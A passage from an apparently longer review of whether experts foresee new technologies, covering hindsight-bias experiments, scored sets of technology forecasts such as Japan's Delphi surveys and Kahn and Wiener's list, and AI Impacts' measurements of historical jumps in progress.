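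Detailed cases can also show how experts go wrong, which a count of errors cannot. *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (Seawright and Gerring, 2008) discusses deviant cases, which researchers choose because the outcome was surprising, to find causes that earlier theories missed. After reading Clarke's two chapters, for example, someone who hears an expert dismiss a new technology knows to ask whether the expert has found an obstacle in the known facts or is only assuming that nobody will discover anything new. Yudkowsky's account of where "fifty years" comes from also explains how experts can go wrong.

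But the explanations also need to be tested on cases other than the ones that suggested them. Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, argue that scholars who study a few cases should worry about selection bias even if they don't want to generalise, and warn that extreme cases can lead them to overcomplicated explanations. A collector of failed predictions runs a related risk of blaming an error on a way of thinking that usually serves experts well, such as Newcomb's arithmetic of weight and wing area.

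## Experiments on hindsight bias

People who know an outcome tend to think it was more foreseeable than it was. This hindsight bias affects how they judge even a fairly chosen forecast, unlike survivorship bias, which affects which forecasts they remember. Psychologists can study hindsight bias without relying on famous cases by randomly choosing who learns an outcome and comparing those people with others who don't know it.

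### Four endings to one war

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In the first experiment, students at two Israeli universities read passages of about 150 words. One described a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas were few but brave and used to the mountains, while the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses".

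Each student divided 100 per cent among four possible results. One group of twenty read only the passage. Four more groups of twenty also read a sentence that presented one of the results as the true one. For three of these four groups, the sentence was false.

| Result of the war | Average probability from students who knew no result | Average from students who read that it happened |
|---|---|---|
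| British victory (the true result) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran the same test with accounts of a near-riot in Atlanta and of two psychotherapy patients. In all 24 comparisons, students gave a higher probability to the result they had read about. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. Only about 2 per cent of these students called the result certain.

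Knowing the result also changed which details seemed important. Students rated each detail's relevance on a seven-point scale. In a Hebrew-speaking class, those who knew no result rated the officers' hard-won caution 4.28 on average, those who had read of a British victory rated it 5.78, and those who had read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11.

Raising a probability after learning the result is sometimes reasonable. Someone who draws two red balls and two blue ones from an urn, and then another blue one, should raise their estimate of how many balls are blue. Similarly, learning who won a colonial war may teach a reader something about such wars in general. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study in which people who showed hindsight bias also made better estimates about new cases.

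Fischhoff avoided this problem in his other two experiments by asking what people would have thought without knowing the result. He gave 80 students a result and asked them to answer as if they had not seen it. Their probabilities for that result were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who did not know it. He then asked 94 students to guess the answers of other students who did not know what had happened. Those who had read a result guessed 8.7 points higher, on average, than those who had not.

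### Misremembering one's own forecasts

Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested people's memory of their own forecasts in *I Knew It Would Happen*, a report they published as a journal article the following year. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked Israeli students to estimate the probabilities of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao Zedong or an agreement on a joint space programme. Between two weeks and several months later, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates, or reconstruct any they had forgotten. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, which uses the study to warn analysts about their own memories, puts the number of participants at 119.

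About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67 per cent when they recalled their forecasts after two weeks, and 84 per cent after three to six months. The effect was much weaker for events they believed had not happened. Only 57 per cent tended to remember giving those events lower probabilities than they really had, which is not clearly different from chance.

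The original forecasts were fairly well calibrated except for unlikely events. Students believed that about 10 per cent of the events they had given no chance had occurred. But when they recalled their forecasts, they remembered giving very few of the events that occurred a probability below 30 per cent, so most of the big surprises had disappeared.

Fischhoff and Beyth thought misremembering forecasts would keep people from learning. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30 per cent chance, sees it happen and remembers having said 50. The forecaster may decide to prepare for anything with a 50 per cent chance, and the next event with a 30 per cent chance will still be a surprise.

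### The size of the effect

Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined the results of 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it more probable. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.42). If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65 per cent of people who don't. A correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two results agree well.

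Christensen-Szalanski and Willham estimated that hindsight bias would change the decisions of 0 to 27 per cent of people, depending on how familiar the task is and what they learn about the outcome.

Recent replications disagree. Chen, Kwan and colleagues repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations (*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, 2021). Seda and colleagues repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of only 0.12 (*Hindsight Bias*, 2025). An online atlas of replications lists another failure, from 2024, under Fischhoff's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* (1975), but that study's title and result are so similar to Seda's that the two may not be independent. The effect is probably real, given the long record of positive results, but it is less dependable than its fame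 suggests.

Hindsight bias may be weaker still when scientists judge their own work. Blank, Kieslich and colleagues surveyed 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences (*Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, 2026). Some had preregistered their studies, recording their plans before seeing any results. If hindsight had altered the memories of those who hadn't preregistered, they should have found their results more expected than the others did, but the correlation between preregistration and how expected the results seemed was almost exactly zero (−0.01). Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, quotes their conclusion that the generality of hindsight bias "has been overestimated".

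### What makes it larger or smaller

Guilbault and colleagues found larger effects for almanac questions, which test general knowledge, than for real events or case histories. The average effect of 0.39 may therefore be too high an estimate for someone judging a historical episode. They also found larger effects for neutral outcomes than for good or bad ones.

Surprise at an outcome can strengthen hindsight bias or counteract it. In Fischhoff's first experiment, reading about an unlikely result raised the odds people gave it by a larger factor than reading about a likely one did. But remembering the surprise may have the opposite effect. Nixon's trips produced fewer agreements than many observers expected, and about 60 per cent of one class tended to remember the probabilities they had given to things that did not happen as higher than they were. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that these students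 remembered their surprise. People who lived through the news of Hiroshima may similarly have remembered how unexpected it was, which later readers of a history book could not do.

Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about hindsight bias does not help, but he thinks helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand might. *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (Slovic and Fischhoff, 1977) found that asking people how a scientific experiment could have turned out differently reduced the bias but did not remove it. Guilbault and colleagues found that effects were, on average, no smaller in studies that tried to reduce the bias, so this remedy is promising at best.

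The experiments closest to the history of technology come from patent law. An inventor cannot patent something that would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field, and courts have to judge this after they have seen the invention. *Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel 2006) was the first study to test hindsight bias in these decisions. Mandel gave mock jurors the background to an invention and the problem its inventor faced, and gave some of them one more sentence revealing the solution.

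Mandel later summarised the results in *A Nonobvious Comparison*. For a baseball training product, 34 per cent of jurors who did not know the solution thought it would have been obvious, compared with 71 per cent of those who did. For a fishing lure, the figures were 23 and 54 per cent. Instructions warning jurors about hindsight made no significant difference.

These jurors resemble Bohr, who called himself a fool when Frisch explained fission to him. *The Road Not Taken*, a study of accepted and rejected patent applications, suggests that this happens because people who know which path led to an invention find it hard to appreciate the good reasons for trying a different one. The study also argues that the risk is greatest when inventors move into less familiar technology, as the Wrights and Szilard did.

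Mandel, however, asked jurors whether a solution was obvious, not when someone would find it. Most of the other experiments had nothing to do with technology. Fischhoff's students spent less than half an hour on events they knew almost nothing else about, whereas Rutherford had studied nuclei for decades when he dismissed atomic power. None of these studies followed experts who forecast a technology over many years.

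### Were the signs unclear?

Yudkowsky uses hindsight bias to defend his claim that people rarely see a major technology coming. He argues that readers of history know what to notice and settle on a single meaning for each piece of evidence, but people at the time "don't know which signs are which". Fischhoff's relevance ratings support this well, because the British officers' hard-won caution seemed important mainly to students who thought the British had won. History books may spread the bias, since the dissertation *I knew it all along* reports that writers with more hindsight bias produce more distorted accounts, which can then increase their readers' bias.

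The experiments therefore support the inference that the approach of flight or fission was harder to see than it now appears, but not necessarily that it was much harder. In an earlier post, *Hindsight bias*, Yudkowsky wrote that people who know the answer "vastly overestimate" how predictable it was. This fits Mandel's baseball product but not the modest average in the meta-analyses. An event that looks more predictable than it was may still have been partly predictable. Fischhoff's students who weren't told the outcome still rated a British victory as the most likely of the four, by a small margin.

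Yudkowsky goes well beyond the experiments when he says that people have usually had no clue what was coming three months before it happened. Only records from the time can show whether he is right, and they are mixed. Szilard gave up on the chain reaction in the same month that Hahn and Strassmann found evidence of fission. But in October 1903 the Wrights knew they were nearly ready, and in July 1957 a Soviet scientist named the two months in which Sputnik might fly. Hindsight bias is still a good reason to read old newspapers and letters, as Yudkowsky recommends, instead of trusting a tidy history.

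### Were the doubters foolish?

A critic of the anecdotes can use the same experiments to defend the experts. When somebody who knows the outcome second-guesses a decision, Fischhoff wrote, bad luck can look like "incompetence, folly, or worse". Bernstein and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward*, give a painful example from Italy. In 2012 a court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in jail for failing to warn the public about an earthquake that killed 300 people. (An appeal court later cleared the scientists.)

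In Fischhoff's third experiment, people who knew an outcome overestimated how likely it had seemed to those who did not. This bias makes a doubter appear to have missed something that everyone else could see. It is why Bush's testimony about the 3,000-mile rocket sounds worse today than it should.

The doubts were not necessarily sound, since that depends on what each speaker could have known. Rutherford's were sound for the reactions he knew, but the *New York Times* writer who mocked Goddard would have been wrong about rockets even if nobody had ever reached the Moon.

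Yudkowsky and the critic can both be right. If the signs were unclear, the people who missed them were not fools, and Yudkowsky's explanation of why experts say "fifty years" does not assume they were. But the anecdotes persuade people partly because they make the experts look ridiculous. Once a listener corrects for hindsight, the experts look like competent people who missed something hard to see, and the anecdotes give less reason to distrust experts in general.

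The correction applies to overpromises too, since knowing that fusion power did not arrive by 1975 makes Bhabha look more reckless than he may have been. It may matter less for overpromises, because Fischhoff and Beyth found a weaker effect for events that did not happen. But their study of students' memories of two state visits is weak evidence for a rule about technology.

### What inventors remember

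Hindsight bias can also change an inventor's memory. Wilbur Wright recalled in 1908 that he had expected flight to take fifty years. The students in the Nixon study tended to err in the other direction, remembering more confidence in what had happened than they'd had. Failure seems to make founders remember being less confident of success than they were. Scribbr's *What Is Hindsight Bias?* cites a survey of 705 entrepreneurs whose start-ups failed. Before the failure, 77.3 per cent expected success, but afterwards fewer remembered having expected it.

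If hindsight bias altered Wilbur's memory, he was probably even more pessimistic in 1901 than he later said. A critic who suspects him of exaggerating his despair needs another explanation, such as his wish to amuse a banquet. The same reasoning applies, less securely, to Szilard's recollection that Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at ten per cent. Somebody who knows that the reactor worked should tend to remember the figure as higher than it was, but Szilard was recalling an argument in which he had been right, and that may have led him to remember it as lower.

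Neither man's story is as reliable as Szilard's December 1938 letter to the Admiralty, which he wrote before he knew that uranium could split.

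## Scored sets of technology forecasts

Hindsight cannot change a forecast printed at the time, and a researcher can mostly avoid the selection problem by scoring every forecast in a source instead of choosing among them. The researcher picks the source before looking at the outcomes, lists all its forecasts, sets a rule for what counts as fulfilled, and has judges apply it. Dull forecasts then count as much as ridiculous ones, and the result is a base rate, at least for that source.

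Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in those fifty years with what had happened since. Kelvin, Newcomb and Rutherford made their dismissals in the same period. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true, although even the newest were about 35 years old. Predictions about a technology's effects did significantly worse than predictions about the technology itself. Chanute's mistake about the uses of the aeroplane was a mistake about effects.

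### Forecasts for 2000 and 2020

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of eight experts rate each forecast. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes the method. A rating of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, 3 meant that it had not happened yet, and 5 meant that the expert wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. This is fairly strict, because a forecast with seven ratings of 2 and one 3 averages 2.125 and fails.

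About 45 per cent of the forecasts passed. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and the many uses of lasers. Two of the four lowest-rated forecasts were about human hibernation, and another was about using nuclear explosives for mining. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, but in every other field fewer than about half were. Albright thinks this is because computers and communication equipment were already improving and getting cheaper at a steady rate in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend.

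Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list. It is not quite clear what they meant, but they also gave a shorter list of "less likely" innovations, with odds that work out to between one in six and five in six. Muehlhauser infers that they thought each of the hundred innovations on the main list was more than five-sixths likely. If so, they were badly overconfident.

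Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reached a much more favorable result. Working at the US Army Research Laboratory, they collected 81 statements about the weapons and equipment of 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a thriller. A forecast counted as true if, anywhere in the world, a finished system had passed its tests, a company was selling one, or somebody was using one, even experimentally. Ten senior Army scientists judged the statements and could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76, even though the paper came out two years before the forecasts fell due.

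They also found that forecasts about gathering and processing information scored higher (0.87) than forecasts about physical things such as guns, armour and vehicles (0.65). In the information group, 36 of 38 statements were at least half true, compared with 30 of 43 in the physical group. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0044).

Kott and Perconti's rule required only one working system, and some of the military forecasts were easy, such as that armies would widely use computers on the battlefield. Nobody asked ordinary educated people in 1967 or 1996 to judge either set of forecasts, so there is no baseline for how hard they were. The scores therefore don't show that military forecasters are better than Kahn and Wiener.

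In both studies, the judges asked whether something had happened by a certain date. A forecast that a technology will arrive by 2000 can fail only if the technology is late, so the forecast counts as a success even if the technology arrives twenty years early. Albright's result shows that Kahn and Wiener were too optimistic about the innovations they listed, since they expected many more to succeed. But it cannot show how often experts are too pessimistic, because the scoring does not record how early a technology arrived.

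### Forecasts scored in both directions

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a rule that can detect both early and late arrivals. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, a forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 would succeed if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. Of forecasts up to ten years ahead, 38 to 39 per cent succeeded, compared with 14 per cent of longer ones.

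Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than others, but the reason was not clear from the data.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate how long something would take as to underestimate it. This is the most direct evidence on the direction of error, and it favours neither those who cite Rutherford nor those who cite fusion. However, early and late errors may differ in size even if they are equally common. A technology expected in ten years can arrive at most ten years early, but it can arrive fifty years late or never. Fye and colleagues also excluded forecasts more than twenty years ahead as outliers, so their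 result covers few claims that a technology is "fifty years" away.

Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up to fill this gap, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which included at least 400 forecasts. Open Philanthropy then advised readers not to draw major conclusions from it, partly because Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1972 forecast in the set was that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The level was about 370 that year and reached 380 around 2005. Judged by date, the forecast was off by only about five years in 28, but it overstated the rise between 1972 and 2000 by about a quarter.

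### Japan's national surveys

The largest set of scored forecasts comes from Japan, where the government has surveyed experts roughly every five years since 1971 about technologies that might arrive in the next thirty years. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts estimate when each topic will be realised, see a summary of everybody's answers, and then answer again. The median answer becomes the forecast. The 1971 survey had 644 topics and the 1992 survey had 1,149, and between 1,300 and 2,500 experts responded each time.

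Panels of specialists later judged each topic fully realised, partly realised or not realised. Yokoo (2011) reports in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* that about 70 per cent of the topics in the first five surveys had been at least partly realised by the end of 2009. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) describes a further scoring of 1,596 topics, mostly from the 1997 and 2001 surveys. About 70 per cent of these were also judged at least partly realised.

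Most of that 70 per cent consists of partial credit. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results about twenty years after each survey:

| Survey | Year of scoring | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
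| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The experts of 1992 were right about one topic in ten if only full success counts, and two in three if partial success also counts. The institute points out that later surveys had more topics about a technology coming into widespread use, which is hard to judge, so panels often chose "partly". The falling figures in the third column therefore do not prove that the experts got worse.

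### One survey counted in full

The 1971 survey can provide examples of all four combinations of forecast and outcome, including the sound dismissals that collectors of anecdotes leave out. The official scoring left them out too. *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey* reports that NISTEP, the institute that now runs the surveys, assessed 530 of the 644 topics, choosing those that experts had expected to arrive before 1991 and those expected later that had already arrived.

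If NISTEP dropped topics only because experts had expected them later and they had not arrived, the experts had been right so far about all 114 missing topics. Of the 530 topics that NISTEP scored, 64 per cent, or about 339, were at least partly realised. The other 191 were overpromises, because experts had expected every unrealised topic in the set by then.

The number of early surprises can only be estimated. Yokoo found that twenty years after a survey, 20 to 30 per cent of the topics that experts had expected to take longer than that had already been at least partly realised. If that range holds for the 1971 survey, the 114 are the other 70 to 80 per cent, and there were about 30 to 50 early surprises.

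| Experts' forecast in 1971 | At least partly realised by about 1990 | Not realised |
|---|---|---|
| Within about twenty years | Correct: 290–310 | Overpromise: 191 |
| Later than that | Early surprise: 30–50 | Sound dismissal: 114 |

Overpromises outnumber early surprises by roughly four to one or more, mainly because the experts expected most of the topics within twenty years. The error rates are closer, at about 40 per cent for forecasts of "within twenty years" and 20 to 30 per cent for forecasts of "later". An expert in 1971 who said that a technology was more than twenty years off was usually right, but not often enough for a listener to treat the forecast as certain.

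These figures also bear on the insensitivity claim. The experts had forecast "later" for 37 per cent of the technologies that did not arrive, but for only 9 to 15 per cent of those that did. They were thus at least twice as likely to say "later" about a technology that did not arrive, so their answer was informative. However, a single survey scored after twenty years cannot test Yudkowsky's claim, which concerns the last five years before a technology arrives.

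A forecast's score also depends on when it is scored. In 1992 Japanese experts expected a permanently staffed base on the Moon in 2015. In 2009 they were right that the base was still some years away, but since 2015 their forecast has been too optimistic.

### Cloning and cancer

In the 1992 survey, experts expected 46 life-science topics to arrive after 2010. Panels found that 29 of these had been at least partly realised by the end of 2009. Experts had also expected many energy and space topics to take a long time, and in those fields only one or two came early. Yokoo suspects that experts too readily assume that anything difficult in biology must take a long time.

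Forecasts about the same disease could err in opposite directions. The experts of 1992 expected a treatment for AIDS by 2006 and an HIV vaccine by 2003. Doctors had effective drug combinations by 1996, but there was still no vaccine when the panels scored the forecasts.

The Japanese surveys also come closest to asking the same field the same question repeatedly before a technology arrives. In 1971 experts expected scientists to clone laboratory animals from body cells by 2000, which was off by only a few years. The 1997 survey had a similar topic about livestock, and experts expected it by 2015. They answered just before February 1997, when scientists in Scotland announced that they had already cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a body cell.

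The surveys have also asked repeatedly when there would be a way to stop cancer from spreading through the body. In 1977, experts expected this by 1993. In 1982 they expected it by 1999 or 2003, in 1987 by 2002 or 2005, and in 1992 by 2007 or 2011. (Where there are two dates, the topic appeared under both medicine and life science.) In the survey published in 2010, they expected it by 2023. The expected date was always about 13 to 21 years after the survey.

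Someone who heard forecasts of "18 years" for cloning and "15 to 20 years" for stopping metastasis in early 1997 could not have known from them that one of the two had already been achieved. This is the problem Yudkowsky describes. But Yokoo chose these topics to illustrate weaknesses of the method, so they show only that experts can be insensitive in this way. The full count for 1971 suggests that they usually are not. Yokoo also blames the use of the median, which hides the few respondents who foresee a breakthrough.

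### Vague forecasts and generous judges

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which did not define how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Even a forecast that looks precise can be hard to score. The Japanese experts of 1992 expected scientists to sequence all the DNA bases in human chromosomes by 2010. In 2003 the Human Genome Project announced that it had finished, but it had left out about 8 per cent of the genome, and the first sequence without gaps appeared in 2022. The forecast was seven years too late or twelve years too early, depending on which sequence counts.

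Judges can settle such doubts generously. Panels found thirteen topics from the 1992 survey that had arrived more than five years ahead of the forecast, but judged them all only "partially realized". They include artificial intelligence that mimics the brain's thought process, an explanation of how individuals age, and a balance in the earth's heat budget. A stricter panel in 2009 might well have accepted none of these three. However, the panels did not compare expected and actual years, so a technology that experts expected in 2008 but that arrived in 1996 did not make the list.

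Kott and Perconti's most favourable figure, 89 per cent, comes from counting a forecast as correct if people had made significant progress on the technology and were still investing in it. That test is loose enough that Bhabha's forecast of fusion power would pass. The judges were Army scientists assessing whether forecasts can guide the Army's research spending, and they had to interpret vague statements. Outside judges would be more convincing, though these were not necessarily biased.

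People who write lists of future technologies tend to choose what they hope to see, which makes them optimistic. The Japanese surveys are partly meant to guide research, so a topic that experts rate as important may attract money that helps it come true. The organisers also sometimes included rival technologies to find out which one experts preferred, so those topics could not all succeed. Muehlhauser adds that forecasters rarely had much incentive to be accurate, since in most cases nobody planned to check their forecasts.

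Forecasters also seldom said how confident they were. A forecaster whose predictions come true half the time has a poor record if they were 90 per cent sure of each, but an excellent one if they were 50 per cent sure. Muehlhauser searched for a study of many long-range forecasts that avoided all these problems and did not find one.

### The missing dismissals

These sets contain almost no forecasts that something will *not* happen. Kahn and Wiener listed only innovations they expected, and the Japanese topics describe achievements. Kott and Perconti's 81 statements include a handful of negative ones, nearly all from a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon. He thought, for example, that laser weapons and electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms by 2020. Other writers in the set contradicted him by forecasting an electromagnetic gun on a gunship and an airborne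 laser that could destroy aircraft.

This gap makes most of the studies useless for comparing dismissals with overpromises. A book of a hundred forecasts, all predicting that something will happen, could contain a hundred overpromises but no false dismissals, even if its author left out real possibilities because they seemed absurd. Citing Albright's 55 failures to show that experts overpromise more often than they wrongly dismiss possibilities is the same mistake as citing Rutherford, Wright and Fermi to show the opposite.

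Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count technologies that appeared by 2020 but that nobody in their sources had forecast. They consider failing to forecast a technology just as serious as making a false forecast. Scoring a list of forecasts cannot find the most complete surprises, which are the technologies that no expert thought to put on the list.

Wise scored predictions of change and predictions that things would stay as they were, and found no significant difference in accuracy between them. This supports distrusting dismissals of new technology as much as promises about it.

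In a study that Kott and Perconti summarise, researchers in 1981 recorded forecasts that nine of 18 possible developments in mental health care would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 forecasts had proved right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the forecasters probably had some skill. But 18 forecasts about health services provide little basis for conclusions about technology.

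The far-off topics in the Japanese surveys are the best substitute, although "more than twenty years away" is a much weaker claim than "impossible". The organisers wanted topics that might happen within thirty years, so they had no reason to ask about perpetual motion or anything else that seemed hopeless. If they had included such topics, the share of far-off forecasts that failed would probably have been lower than 20 to 30 per cent.

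A forecaster can avoid the gap by writing down dismissals with dates. On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel, many with a year before which he did not expect the event to happen. In *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks (2019) began marking them and promised to do so every year until 2050. Because he fixed the list in advance, his correct dismissals will count along with his mistakes.

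### The direction of error and the value of expertise

The studies differ in which mistakes their scoring could reveal:

| Study | Forecasts | Years ahead | Fulfilled | Mistakes it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Various | Under half | Wrong promises and wrong predictions of no change |
| Albright | 100 innovations for 2000 | 33 | About 45% | Late arrivals only |
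| Yokoo | Five surveys, 644 to 1,149 topics each | Up to 30 | About 70%, mostly in part | Late arrivals and some early ones |
| Fye and colleagues | Forecasts from many sources | Up to 20 | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond | Late and early arrivals |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about 2020 | 20–29 | 76%, with partial credit | Late arrivals and a few wrong dismissals |

Only the Japanese surveys and Fye and colleagues' study provide much evidence about the direction of forecasting errors. Fye and colleagues found early and late errors about equally common, while overpromises clearly outnumbered early surprises in the 1971 survey. Neither result supports a general rule that technology arrives sooner than experts expect. But early surprises were too common for the famous cases to be called freak events. In Japanese forecasts of the life sciences, they were the usual outcome for topics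 that experts had placed far in the future.

Information technology is the most consistent exception to the generally poor record. Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found that forecasts about it were more accurate than others. This is encouraging for people who forecast computing by extending measured trends, but the forecasts were mostly about equipment and its uses, so the finding may not apply to predictions about AI itself.

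Wise found that among Americans making forecasts before 1941, general technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. People at the time would have had little reason to prefer a specialist's forecast to another educated person's, whether the specialist was promising something or dismissing it. The finding does not show that laymen did better.

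Skill at forecasting may matter more than knowledge of the subject. In the Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ordinary participants did about as well as chance a year before a question closed, but the best performers ("superforecasters") did substantially better. Most of the questions ran for one to six months, so the results can't show whether the same people could predict decades ahead when a technology will arrive.

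## Measurements of sudden jumps in technological progress

Measured trends can reveal a technology that nobody forecast, which scoring a list of forecasts cannot do. For example, if records show how fast people crossed the Atlantic over several centuries, a researcher can extend the earlier part of the trend and compare the result with the speeds that followed.

AI Impacts, the research project where Grace works, collected such trends for several years to learn whether progress in AI is likely to jump. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) gives the results. The researchers call a jump a discontinuity and measure its size by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represents.

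### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years the progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that actually passed. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the machine is 95 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts records every jump of more than ten years and calls those of more than a hundred "large". A century of stagnation followed by a century's worth of progress does not count as a jump, because the method subtracts the century that passed.

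AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* measures the speed at which a weapon could cross the Atlantic. Ships and then piloted aircraft had always held the record, and a Lockheed Constellation airliner raised it to 288 knots in 1945. The Soviet R-7 missile of 1957 probably averaged about 10,000 knots. AI Impacts calculated that a missile would have needed 2,314 knots to be 100 years ahead of the trend, and estimated that the R-7 was about 500 years ahead. These figures imply that the record had been rising by about 19 knots a year, since the extra 7,686 knots correspond to another 400 years.

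Researchers at AI Impacts were not sure how fast the R-7 flew, but this hardly affects the result. Even at 5,000 knots, which they thought was about the minimum, it would have been some 240 years ahead. A missile travelling at only 2,314 knots would have come down within 300 kilometres.

Choosing the earlier rate of progress is harder than calculating the size of a jump from it. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts normally assumes that a trend is a straight line or an exponential curve, which puts the ship about 400 years ahead of the trend. But the size of Royal Navy warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and if all ships followed that steeper curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

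To deal with such doubts, a researcher judged whether each jump clearly broke from an established trend, and called those that did "robust". This was necessary because of cases like Columbus's second voyage, which was so much faster than his first that it counts as a jump of 1,465 years, even though he knew where he was going the second time and there was hardly any earlier trend to compare it with.

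### Ten events

AI Impacts studied 38 trends in 21 areas of technology and found 88 jumps of more than ten years' progress in 20 of the trends. Of these jumps, 39 were large, but only 14 of the large ones were robust, and ten events produced all 14.

| Event | Metric | Years ahead of the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
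| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by any object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
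| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBCO, a ceramic, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

The totals differ between versions of the work, and an earlier one had 68 jumps in 17 trends. At a still earlier stage, AI Impacts wrote in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* that jumps of more than ten years were rare and that the researchers had verified about five. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concludes that large jumps are more common than she had thought, though still not that common. The count rose partly because the later, more systematic method picks up many jumps that do not look remarkable on a graph.

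A large technological jump can have little practical importance. The steamship *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words. At that rate, a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The Germans built the Paris Gun, which could shell the city from 75 miles away, mainly to frighten Parisians.

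### Bombs, aeroplanes and rockets

Nuclear weapons are by far the largest jump in the table. Over about a thousand years, the power of the best explosives by weight had doubled twice, from about half that of TNT to about twice. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, a jump of eleven more doublings at once.

However, the bomb was no clear improvement in cost-effectiveness over conventional explosives. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,500. Including the cost of the Manhattan Project, spread over the first nine bombs, raises the figure to $111,000. The comparison is rough because the TNT price excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb, but it shows no sign of a jump in cost-effectiveness.

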